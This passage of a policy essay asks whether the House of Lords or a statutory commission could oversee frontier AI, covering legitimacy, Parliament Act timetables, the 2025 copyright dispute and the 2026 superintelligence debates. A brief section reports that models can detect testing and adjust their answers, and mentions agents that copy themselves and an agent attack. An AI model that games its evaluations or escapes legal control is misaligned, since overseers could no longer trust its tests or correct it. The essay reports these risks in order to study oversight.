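Tucker adds requirements for the design of any agency that passes. The law must set out the agency's purpose, powers and limits, who takes its decisions, and by what procedure. The agency must publish the principles on which it uses its discretion, and show legislators enough of its work for them to debate it. The law must also specify what happens when an emergency takes the agency to the limits of its powers. This last requirement matters a good deal for AI, because new models may be dangerous in ways that nobody foresaw when Parliament wrote the law. A commission that found such a danger could have the power to impose a short pause while ministers and Parliament decided what to do.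 Without such a rule, it would have to let the release go ahead or claim a power the law had not given it.

A commission with a narrow power to stop models could pass most of these tests, though there is real doubt about the fourth, sixth and seventh. An upper chamber would fail the first because it has no defined mission.

### Participation, results and recognition

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation through elections, consultation or representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Courts and central banks rely heavily on output legitimacy, though politicians appoint their members and legislatures write many of their rules.

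For an AI custodian, input legitimacy would require an elected legislature to create it by statute, set its standard after public debate and keep the right to change that standard. People affected by the custodian's decisions would also need a way to be heard. Output legitimacy would require evidence that the custodian prevents harm without unacceptable drawbacks, which is hard to produce because nobody sees the disasters it averts. Rost notes Scharpf's finding that the European Union depends almost entirely on output legitimacy, which becomes fragile when people dispute whether the results are good. An AI custodian that relied on results alone would have this fragile legitimacy from its first controversial decision.

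People may also refuse to accept a body that performs well. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, treats legitimacy as the public's belief that those in power hold it rightfully. He argues that social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a few firms should make the rules for public speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up a court-like Oversight Board that gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri argues that such procedures can make the rulings less arbitrary but can't justify the company's power over public speech.

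He wants institutions that the public already recognises to make the important rules, explain them in terms that local people find credible, and guarantee an impartial review of decisions. Public recognition favours an old parliamentary chamber over a new commission, but people who know the chamber may still object to how its members were chosen.

### Who authorises the rules for AI?

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Abiri argues that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern how AI behaves. He calls this the political community deficit. His example is the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, a 79-page account of the values the company wants them to have. He praises its seriousness and its openness about the company's intentions, but says openness does not give a team in San Francisco the authority to choose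 values for a system that people use in dozens of countries.

Abiri notes that in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The result overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own version and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri objects that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment, which shows that ordinary people can produce workable principles that differ from a company's. But the participants were all Americans, they were deciding how a chatbot should behave rather than who should be able to stop one, and nobody had authorised them to speak for the rest of the public.

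Abiri's other example complicates the appeal to elected government. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. Abiri concludes that legislatures, treaties and the public should settle such questions, so that they don't depend on one chief executive's courage. But in this case the elected executive branch wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI. A custodian that existed only by a minister's decision could hardly have resisted, which is a reason to establish one by statute.

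*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares existing arrangements. Rost asks, among other things, whether each justifies its decisions in terms that people could reasonably accept, whether anyone can hold it to account, whether outsiders have the power to correct or halt the AI systems concerned, and whether affected people can contest decisions. Four of his six cases are most directly relevant to custodians.

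| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Power to correct | Ability to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing |

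These are one analyst's judgements, made with his own framework, and Rost says others could reasonably differ on borderline cases. An elected parliament passed the EU's AI Act after wide consultation. Rost calls it the most democratically authorised AI law in the world, but rates its legitimacy below that of an appointed American regulator. The regulator has a long-standing legislative mandate, and any qualified person can review the evidence behind its approvals. The AI Act leaves unelected standards bodies to turn ideas such as fairness into technical specifications. On this reading, how a law is implemented matters as much for its legitimacy as the vote that passed it. The British institute loses marks partly because a minister created it without legislation and its remit changed twice in 15 months.

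The bottom row matters because critics often compare custodians with an ideal democracy. At present, companies make most of the decisions, and no public gave them the authority to do so. A custodian with only a modest claim to legitimacy could still have a better claim than those companies.

### When the overseer can't follow what it oversees

In an earlier paper on cognitive comparability, Rost argues that delegation works only if whoever hands over power can monitor the agent who receives it, judge its performance and take the power back. A central bank can be rather secretive about its reasoning and remain under control, because legislators can question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and eventually appoint someone else. Rost argues that these checks would all fail together if a superintelligent AI held public office, because each depends on people being able to evaluate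 what the AI is doing.

The paper concerns AI systems that govern, whereas the overseers proposed here would be human. A human commissioner isn't significantly cleverer than the MPs who question her. But Parliament would rely on the commission to judge the companies, and the commission would have to judge AI systems that its staff may not fully understand. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their answers. If a model could fool the commission's tests, the commissioners could give Parliament evidence that was honest and complete but wrong. MPs couldn't easily tell, and replacing the commissioners wouldn't help. Having independent testers check one another's work would help somewhat.

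Scott Veitch, a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that any of this will be enough. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) he describes a "democracy fallacy", the belief that democratic institutions can hold AI to account. His first reason is that democracies have long left great concentrations of private wealth in place, which he thinks is how they normally work. His second is that autonomous AI agents fall outside the law's categories. They can move, copy themselves and change, the threat of prison doesn't deter them, and a court can't put them on trial. He thinks authoritarian states will fail for similar reasons, because intimidation by secret police doesn't work on software.

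If Veitch is right, unelected custodians are no better placed than elected politicians, because they too would work through the law. But his second argument doesn't extend so easily from the agents to the people around them. Companies train the agents, pay for the computers and employ staff who can switch them off, and both the companies and their staff respond to legal threats. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents couldn't have been punished, but OpenAI could still pause its training. The argument would be much stronger if agents could keep running on computers that no identifiable person controlled. His first argument is harder to answer, and it applies to custodians too, because a body that exists only on paper can reassure the public while the companies carry on as before.

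### The House of Lords and the price of election

Dahl's objection applies less to the House of Lords than to a permanent commission of guardians, because the Commons can overrule the Lords and Parliament can reform it. The way its members are selected is harder to defend. The Hereditary Peers Act 2026 removed the remaining hereditary peers, whose presence was hardest to justify. Most of the members who remain were nominated by a prime minister. Some are distinguished scientists or judges and some are former party officials, but they were not chosen for their judgement about AI.

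The Act has not settled the argument. Andy Burnham has proposed a senate of nations and regions, and an October 2026 bill deals with the idea of an alternative second chamber. A senate of that kind would have a clearer claim to speak for the country, especially if voters chose its members. But it might not oversee AI better, because senators who represent places would have reason to protect a data centre or an AI company's jobs at home, while the dangers of a frontier model aren't specific to any region.

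Defenders such as Lord Forsyth and Lord Redwood reply, in different ways, that the Lords doesn't need its own mandate because it doesn't have the last word. This is a good answer for the powers the House has now. Asking someone to think again requires much less authority than telling them to stop, and it adds to the contestatory side of democracy that Pettit wants.

The same reply rules out giving the House much more power over AI. Its unelected membership is tolerable because it is weak, so a power to forbid models would need a stronger justification than its members' experience. Election is the obvious way to supply one, but elected members would have parties to please and campaigns to pay for, and AI companies have plenty of money to spend on politics. The chamber would gain power while losing some of the independence from elections and donors that made it attractive as an overseer.

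Electing overseers for a single long term can ease this conflict a little, because the prospect of having to win re-election does most of the damage to their independence. A British government bill in 2012 would have created a mostly elected upper chamber whose members served single 15-year terms, but the government abandoned it after a rebellion by its own MPs. Such members would have the voters' authority without having to worry about re-election. They would still need a party to select them, however, and a member who misjudged a dangerous model in her second year would keep her seat for another 13 years.

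## What can an upper chamber stop, delay or force?

The House of Lords can delay most laws for about a year and reject most ministerial regulations outright, but it can't tell a company what to build or release. Its everyday work is amending bills. After MPs pass a bill, it goes to the Lords, where peers debate its principle at second reading, examine the text in committee and send it back with amendments. MPs accept each amendment, reject it or propose an alternative. The bill then passes between the Houses, in an exchange known as ping-pong, until they agree on every word. If they can't agree, the bill normally lapses at the end of the parliamentary session, which lasts about a year.

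### Rejecting an AI bill

Before 1911 the Lords could veto almost any bill. The Parliament Act 1911 left them a suspensory veto, which can delay a law but not block it permanently, and a second Act in 1949 shortened the delay from about two years to one. The Commons can now enact a law without the Lords' consent if it passes the same bill in two successive sessions and peers reject it both times. According to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), peers can reject a bill by voting it down, by failing to finish considering it, or by insisting on amendments that MPs refuse. The bill must reach the Lords at least a month before each session ends, and at least a year must pass between the Commons' second reading in the first session and its final vote in the second.

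Suppose that ministers want to license the training of frontier models and peers vote their bill down. The present session began in May 2026, and *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026) puts the usual length of such a session at around twelve months. Nobody has tested how to count the year or the month that the Parliament Act requires. *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, passes on advice to add a day to each for safety. This hypothetical timetable follows that advice.

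| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | The Commons gives the bill its second reading |
| 9 March 2027 | The Commons passes the bill and sends it to the Lords |
| 20 April 2027 | Peers vote it down |
| May 2027 | A new session begins, and ministers reintroduce the same bill |
| 13 January 2028 | Earliest day on which the Commons can pass it again |
| 14 February 2028 | Earliest safe date for it to become law without the Lords, if peers have voted it down again |

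The peers' vote in April delays the bill by just under ten months, because the required year runs from the Commons' second reading. They could delay it longer if they left it in committee without a vote, because nobody could then treat it as rejected until the session was about to end, probably in May 2028. In December 1998 peers voted down a bill on European elections, and it became law without their consent a month later, with ten months of the session still to run. In 2000 they gave a bill on sexual offences a single day in committee, and it became law only on the last day of the session. The whole process can take nearly two years if a bill starts early in one session and the next runs its full length.

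For AI, having to keep the bill the same may do more harm than the wait. In January 2028, MPs would have to pass the same text they passed in March 2027, except for changes from the Lords and updates made necessary by the passage of time. They could send suggested amendments with it, but England and Fox note that peers have never accepted one. A bill that listed specific safety tests could be out of date before it took effect.

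Government lawyers faced a version of this problem in 1949, when a bill to nationalise the steel industry set a transfer date that might arrive before the bill became law. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel notes that letting ministers choose the date would have avoided the problem. The drafters of an AI bill could likewise leave the tests to later regulations, although peers have a stronger veto over regulations than over bills.

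Parliament has used this procedure for only seven laws since 1911, most recently the Hunting Act 2004. Peers often give way because they know MPs can override them, though the Hansard Society says nobody can estimate how often. They also follow the Salisbury convention, which dates from 1945, when a Labour government with a large majority in the Commons faced a House of Lords with few Labour members. The House of Lords Constitution Committee says the convention means that peers give a second reading to any government bill that carries out a manifesto promise, don't wreck it with amendments, and return it to the Commons in reasonable time. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, so the convention would protect a bill that kept that promise.

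Delay can still stop a bill from becoming law. In 2025 MPs voted by a majority of 23 for a backbencher's bill to legalise assisted dying. Peers then proposed more than 1,200 amendments. Seven peers tabled or sponsored more than 800 of these, according to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying*, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. In September MPs rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reported. That vote also ruled out using the Parliament Act, so supporters would have to start again, as Nation.Cymru's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales* noted.

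Some MPs may have used the extra year to reconsider, as defenders of second chambers hope. But the freedom from time limits that Lord Forsyth praises also allowed a handful of peers to stall the bill without defeating it in a vote. A backbench bill to ban superintelligence would be just as easy to stall, because its sponsor would depend on the government for parliamentary time.

### Rejecting regulations

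Ministers make a great deal of law through regulations, known as statutory instruments, under powers that earlier Acts gave them. The Parliament Acts don't apply to these instruments, so MPs can't override a Lords vote against one. Some instruments need the approval of both Houses. The Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer motion* explains that others stand unless either House votes against them within 40 days, in which case the government must revoke them.

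Peers hardly ever use this veto. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, calculated in 2016 that one House or the other had rejected only 17 of the 170,000 instruments made since 1950, according to Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*. Peers have had many chances to use the veto. Jenny Jones' *Our right to strike and the Lords right to block* (2023), on the website of a Green peer, counts 110 Lords votes since 1950 on "fatal motions", which would reject an instrument. A loose convention has discouraged such rejections since 1968, though the government's *Strathclyde Review* (2015) described it as "barely a convention at all". The review followed the peers' rejection of cuts to tax credits in 2015, and one of its options was to remove the Lords from the process altogether, so peers risk losing the veto if they use it.

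An AI law would probably leave much of its detail to ministers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, due for its second reading in the Lords in July 2026, would let a minister amend the legislation and issue directions to organisations for national security, according to the House of Lords Library. Suppose an Act required certain safety tests before release and let ministers change the list by statutory instrument. If a minister tried to drop a test that a leading company had failed, peers could reject the change within weeks and the test would stay in force. This power would make the original promise to enforce the tests more credible, and peers would not have to judge the model to use it.

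Peers generally can't amend an instrument, so they couldn't use the same power to add a test that ministers had left out. If they rejected an instrument, the minister could try again with a slightly different one. Directions to a single company usually need no parliamentary approval, so peers might have no vote on some of the most important decisions.

### Forcing a rule on an unwilling government

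Only the Commons can use the Parliament Acts to override the other house. Peers who want a safety rule that ministers oppose can instead write it into a government bill, as they tried to do in 2025 to protect copyright holders from AI companies. If MPs strike the rule out, peers can put it back. If peers keep insisting, ministers must accept the rule, find a compromise or lose the bill for that session. This threat works best when ministers need the bill soon. Peers must also be prepared to lose the rest of the bill, including the parts they support.

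Peers seldom hold out that long. In April 2024 a bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda went between the Houses four times before peers gave up their last two amendments, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?*. Paul Evans, a former Commons clerk, wrote in *Two Houses go to war* that ministers couldn't use the Parliament Act on that bill. A general election was due within the year, so further resistance might have stopped the bill.

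Peers can also introduce their own bills, as Lord Holmes did on AI, but MPs don't have to debate them. Persistent peers more often win a concession, such as a minister's promise to consult or to publish a review by a certain date. That can make a difference when ministers are undecided, but it does little once they have decided against a rule.

### Canada, Germany and Australia

Canada's appointed Senate has a veto over ordinary bills that the elected House of Commons can't override, though senators rarely use it. A tied Senate vote defeated a government bill on abortion in 1991, and in 2010 senators voted down a climate bill that opposition parties had passed in the Commons.

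Germany's Bundesrat, which is made up of members of the state governments, can block laws that need its consent, mainly those that affect the states' finances or the way they administer federal law. It can object to other laws, but a large enough majority in the Bundestag, the elected chamber, can overrule the objection. An AI law might or might not need the Bundesrat's consent, depending partly on what it required of state authorities.

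Australia's elected Senate can reject any bill, although it can't amend the main tax and spending bills. If it refuses a bill twice, at least three months apart, the government can seek an election for every seat in both houses. If the new houses still disagree, their members can settle the matter in a joint sitting, which has happened only once, in 1974. Australian senators can therefore make a government risk its own seats to overrule them. Canada's unelected senators have a veto that is harder to override, but they mostly give way.

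An elected British senate might behave more like Australia's. When the government planned a mostly elected chamber in 2011 and 2012, it believed that the Parliament Acts would still apply, but the lawyers Lord Goldsmith and Lord Pannick told a parliamentary committee otherwise. If they were right, electing the upper chamber could restore the permanent veto that the Lords lost in 1911.

### What committees can demand

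Lords committees normally invite witnesses. If someone refuses, the House can order them to attend or produce documents, and can treat disobedience as contempt of Parliament. But neither House has fined or imprisoned anyone for contempt since the nineteenth century, and lawyers doubt whether either still could.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined repeated requests in 2018 to appear before a Commons committee on disinformation and faced little more than bad publicity. The committee obtained internal Facebook documents that year only because the founder of a small American software company, who had copies from a lawsuit, was visiting London. Parliament can't enforce its orders abroad, and most leading AI companies keep their senior staff and records in the United States. US Senate committees are better placed because defying their subpoenas can be a crime, although the Justice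 Department decides whether to prosecute.

A committee can get only testimony and documents, even from a cooperative witness. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers have to run it for days or weeks, often with its safeguards switched off. Even reconstructing the Hugging Face attack took outside researchers days of work on OpenAI's premises. A Lords committee has a few clerks and advisers, no secure computers for testing models and no right to enter a laboratory. Parliament could create a right of entry by statute, but using it would require inspectors, so it would make more sense to give that right to a regulator.

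Committees have more success with ministers. The government has committed to responding to a Lords committee's report, normally within two months, and peers can then debate the response.

### Thirteen months against seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, roughly eight more models would take the lead in the 13 months between January 2027 and February 2028 in the timetable above. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the rise is within the margin of error, and a new leader isn't necessarily more dangerous. Still, MPs could enact rules for models very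 different from the ones they first debated.

While peers delayed a bill to restrain AI companies, the companies could also keep training and releasing models. Madison's case for delay holds only if the public can safely take time to think, which may not be true here. Britain has no licensing law for frontier AI, so delaying the first one would favour the companies. Delay could work against them only once a strict law existed, by slowing any attempt to weaken it.

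Parliament can act quickly when ministers ask it to. In April 2025 both Houses sat on a Saturday to pass emergency powers over the steel industry, with what the Hansard Society called minimal scrutiny. Ministers could rush through a law on a dangerous AI model in the same way, but peers would then have to give up the careful revision that people value them for.

The House of Lords is best equipped for the last of an overseer's four jobs, making those in power answer for their decisions, and it can do this far better with ministers than with companies. It can judge AI policy, but it can't test a model and learns about one mainly from what others choose to tell it. It can block regulations and delay bills for about a year, but doing so doesn't require any company to pause a training run.

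## What have upper chambers done about AI so far?

The House of Lords appointed its first committee on AI in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out. The committee, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, reported in April 2018. Its members proposed five principles for a code of conduct, one of which was that nobody should give an AI system autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. But they advised against a general law on AI at that stage, because they thought existing regulators could deal with it in their own fields.

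Ministers followed that last piece of advice for years, but it required no action from them, so this is weak evidence of the committee's influence. They were less willing to change course at the committee's request. When it asked for a definition of autonomous weapons closer to the ones other countries used, the Ministry of Defence refused. The committee also hoped that a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would draft the code. Ministers never gave the centre the statutory basis they had planned, and by 2024 it had been renamed and was a unit of the technology department.

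In February 2024 another Lords committee, reporting on large language models, called fears that AI threatens human survival exaggerated and urged ministers to pay more attention to more immediate dangers. That May, peers passed Lord Holmes's bill to create an AI authority, but it lapsed later in the month because the prime minister had called a general election.

### Copyright and AI training in 2025

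Peers went much further in 2025, when they defeated the government five times over copyright. AI companies train their models on huge quantities of text, music and pictures, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation in which its preferred option was to let them do this without permission unless the copyright owner opted out. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits as a crossbencher (a peer with no party), argued that owners already had rights but couldn't enforce them, because they didn't know which works the companies had taken. She used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was then going through the Lords and was mostly about other things, to demand that the companies disclose this.

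The Lords figures below are from the official voting lists in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Commons figures are from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) and its page on *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025), and from TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025).

| Lords vote in 2025 | What peers demanded | For and against | Response of MPs |
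|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Explicit application of British copyright law to AI companies, with disclosure and a way to seek redress | 145–126 | Removed |
| 12 May | Draft regulations within 12 months, requiring companies to publish what they train on | 272–125 | Rejected on 14 May, 297–168 |
| 19 May | Draft regulations within six months of a government report, with enforcement optional | 289–118 | Rejected on 22 May |
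| 2 June | A ministerial statement and a draft bill | 242–116 | Rejected on 3 June, 317–185 |
| 4 June | The same again | 221–116 | Rejected on 10 June, 303–189, with a smaller offer in its place |

Kidron asked for less as the dispute went on. Her amendment of 12 May would have obliged ministers to make companies publish enough information for copyright owners to identify all their works in a model's training data. Companies would also have had to name the bots that collected material for them. PPA (2025), the trade body for magazine publishers, explained that MPs rejected this because enforcing it might have cost public money, over which the Commons has the final say. Kidron then made enforcement optional by changing a "must" to a "may", but MPs rejected that version too. By June she was asking only for a statement on the scale of the infringement and a draft bill for Parliament to examine,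 neither of which would have put an immediate duty on any company.

Conservative opposition to a new government explains only some of these defeats. On 12 May, 156 of the 272 peers who voted for the amendment were Conservatives, according to UK Parliament, and without them the government would have won by 125 votes to 116. A week later, the number of crossbenchers voting with Kidron rose from 39 to 67 and the number of Labour rebels from 7 to 18, and UK Parliament's voting lists show that she would have won without any Conservative votes. The same was true on 2 June, when only 95 Conservatives supported her. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who works on machine learning, was one of the few crossbenchers to vote against her, and he did so all three times.

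The government argued that it couldn't decide what the law should be until it had analysed the more than 11,500 responses to its consultation. It also pointed out that the bill did not weaken copyright. Kidron replied on 4 June that refusing to help copyright owners find out who was taking their work was not a neutral position, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records.

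On the same day, the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, warned peers that they could destroy the whole bill, a move she called "unprecedented", according to Parallel Parliament. A bill falls if both Houses keep insisting on their positions and neither offers an alternative. This one contained new offences for sexual deepfakes and help for bereaved parents who wanted their children's online data preserved. Peers insisted anyway, by 221 votes to 116, but MPs kept the bill alive by offering amendments of their own.

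Peers gave way on 11 June. Kidron had already said that she did not want to bring the bill down. Another crossbencher, the composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton, proposed requiring companies to publicly disclose which copyright works they had used, unless they held a licence. Copyright owners would enforce the rule in court, at no cost to the government. He then withdrew the proposal without a vote, saying "We can only do so much here." By then, according to Westminster Brief, peers had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on the last four rounds with the Commons.

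Lord Forsyth, now Lord Speaker, was one of the angriest speakers that evening, though he defends the House on the grounds that it knows when to yield. He said his party expected its peers not to challenge the Commons repeatedly, but argued that this restraint depended on MPs showing some respect for the Lords' arguments. He thought even a modest concession would have ended the dispute.

### What the copyright fight changed

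The government made some concessions, but they all concerned its own work and timetable. It promised an economic impact assessment, a report on copyright and AI that would cover more topics than first planned, and a progress statement after six months. It also cut the deadline for the report from 12 months to nine, in amendments reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and set up working groups of parliamentarians and technical specialists. The bill became law on 19 June 2025 without requiring AI companies to disclose anything.

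The progress statement appeared on 15 December 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026). The report followed on 18 March 2026, the last day of the nine-month period described in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). The duty to publish the report came from the compromise between the Houses, according to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026).

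UK ministers dropped their preference for letting companies train on copyright works unless owners opted out in the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and declined to change copyright law until they had better evidence. They agreed that owners would benefit from knowing what companies train on, but proposed to develop "best practice" with the industry, watch how disclosure rules worked in other countries, and consider legislation later. There was still no draft bill nine months after peers gave up their demand for one.

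It's hard to say how much credit peers deserve for the end of the opt-out plan. The plan was never in the bill, so no Lords vote could have removed it, and most of the 11,520 people and organisations who answered the consultation opposed it. Many used template letters that campaigners had circulated. But the report says it was produced because of the debates on the bill. Without those debates, ministers could have left the consultation unanswered for much longer. The accompanying impact assessment, which the Act also required, set out the likely costs and benefits of each option and where the evidence was limited, which gave both sides more specific points to debate.

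The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on AI and copyright shortly before the government published its own, as noted in SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). Ministers promised to consider the committee's findings carefully.

### Deepfakes and children's use of social media

The same data bill contains a clearer success that got far less attention. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had introduced her own bill to criminalise creating sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent. Ministers resisted at first, then amended the data bill to make it an offence to create such images or ask someone else to create them. In 2026 peers used a bill on crime and policing to press for further measures, and in February the government announced that it would require websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint.

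Baroness Owen had advantages that Baroness Kidron lacked. Labour had already promised to act on sexual deepfakes, hardly anyone would defend the people who make them, and a ban placed little burden on the AI companies whose investment ministers wanted.

In January 2026, peers also voted by 261 to 150 to add a ban on social media for under-16s to a bill about children and schools. The government had just announced a consultation on the idea. MPs later replaced the ban with a power for ministers to impose restrictions without another Act. This is only partly a case about AI, but as in the copyright dispute, peers wanted a rule and ministers wanted time to consult. This time peers at least got the new power.

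### The superintelligence debates of 2026

In January 2026 the Lords discussed superintelligence three times in three weeks. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it. The debate lasted 52 minutes and ended without a vote, because the Lords doesn't vote on questions of this kind.

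Most of the speakers were worried, but about different things. Parallel Parliament shows Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park asking who should have access to advanced chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Baroness Kidron was more concerned that Britain was coming to depend on American companies whose systems it could not inspect. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that today's language models would lead to human-level intelligence and talked about power cuts and damaged undersea cables. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, said the AI Security Institute was finding out what models do but not what they should do, and proposed a commission of ethicists, philosophers and social scientists, modelled on the Warnock committee.

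Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that a project worth up to £15 million would fund research on keeping advanced systems under control. He wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI at the point where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general-purpose models a free pass. Lord Leong answered that AI has many layers and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally doubted that a single bill could cover everything.

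Peers got much the same reply at question time on 26 January. One complained that, 18 months after Labour's manifesto promised binding rules, the government hadn't even published a consultation. The minister would not speculate about future legislation. When asked about an ethics commission, she neither accepted nor rejected the idea, according to Westminster Brief, and said the institute was already studying AI's implications for society.

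Three days later, in Lord Hunt's debate on an international moratorium, Lord Tarassenko objected that it would be unenforceable. He said he had reached this view after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but he didn't explain why in his four-minute speech. The usual argument is that developers can work in any country, and a government that suspects others of cheating has little reason to hold back.

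Lord Goldsmith's questions about chips suggest a partial answer to Lord Tarassenko's objection. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Governments could therefore keep track of much of the equipment. Tracking would work less well if developers found ways to train dangerous models on fewer chips, or if one of the countries that control the supply refused to join. The objection is therefore strong against a ban by Britain alone, but weaker against an agreement that included the United States and China.

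He supported Baroness Harding's commission and wanted the government to consult on rules for general-purpose AI. He said the consultation should consider establishing the AI Security Institute in statute and legally requiring companies to open their models for testing, which they now do voluntarily. This was more practical than the moratorium because it addressed a weakness that Parliament could fix without anyone else's agreement.

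The campaign then moved to the Commons. Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, and the letter to Burnham from more than 70 MPs and peers followed three days later. Stan lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and two peers who had spoken on 8 January, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international ban. The government refused to support the bill, which was due its second reading on 13 November.

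By late November Burnham was using much stronger language. He told the Commons Liaison Committee that people must always keep control of AI systems, announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street set out four aims for a "Manchester Compact" between governments: AI that does what people want and can be stopped when it goes wrong, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. In a sense the signatories got the G20 attention to superintelligence they had asked for, but they wanted to prohibit the technology and Burnham's compact would regulate it.

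### Senates abroad

The US Senate has cast the most consequential vote on AI of any upper chamber. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. State officials from both parties objected, and a compromise between two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, and the House then accepted the bill without it. Had the clause survived, states that have since passed laws on frontier AI might have been unable to enforce them.

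The Senate is elected, and its members' dependence on voters seems to have helped defeat the clause. Senators represent whole states, and many states had AI laws to defend, on subjects such as children's safety and the imitation of musicians' voices. The Senate also has equal power over legislation, so the House couldn't simply restore the clause, as MPs can in Britain. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

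Senators have been less decisive about making their own rules. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the matching bill in the House, which would halt work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the new department had staff and safety rules. Anyone who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills went to committees, and neither has become law.

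Australia's Senate set up a select committee on AI in 2024. In its final report that November, the committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI that would treat general-purpose models such as ChatGPT as high-risk. It also criticised Amazon, Google and Meta for avoiding questions about their training data. A year later the Australian government published a national plan that relied mainly on existing laws. The Senate is elected and can reject bills, but it did no better than the House of Lords did when the Lords could only recommend, because a veto is of little use for getting a law that the government won't introduce.

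Canadian senators never voted on their country's main AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, because it was still in a Commons committee when it lapsed in January 2025.

### How often do defeats in the Lords last?

Meg Russell and her colleagues at the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London, have studied what happens after the Lords defeats a government. They start from 1999, when Parliament removed most of the hereditary peers. In *A Stronger Second Chamber?*, Russell (2010) argued that this seemed to have strengthened the House, though many people had expected it to do the reverse. No party has had a majority there since, and defeats have become common.

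*The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords*, by Russell and Maria Sciara, traces the defeats of the early years through to the final text of each law. It reports that the Commons did not routinely reverse them and that ministers substantially accepted many, including some on important policies. The Constitution Unit usually says that about four in ten defeats largely survive. A later project by Russell and Daniel Gover covered more than 4,000 amendments to 12 bills and found that many of the changes ministers made in their own name were responses to pressure from MPs and peers.

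On a simple count, the copyright amendments did worse than average, because none of the five government defeats survived. But all five were over the same dispute, so counting them separately makes the Lords look weaker than it was. The count also leaves out the deepfake offences, where ministers gave way before suffering a serious defeat. Mark Shephard, a political scientist at the University of Strathclyde, told the Scottish Parliament that neither the number of defeats nor the number overturned is a good measure of the chamber's impact. A high number may just reflect a stubborn government. Anderson (2022), in *Examining last session's record-breaking number of government defeats*, partly blamed the record 128 defeats of 2021–22 on Boris Johnson's unwillingness to compromise where earlier governments would have.

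Russell and Sciara found that the size of the majority against the government had no significant effect on whether a defeat lasted. The copyright case fits this finding very well, since Baroness Kidron won by 171 votes on 19 May but had gained no concession three days later.

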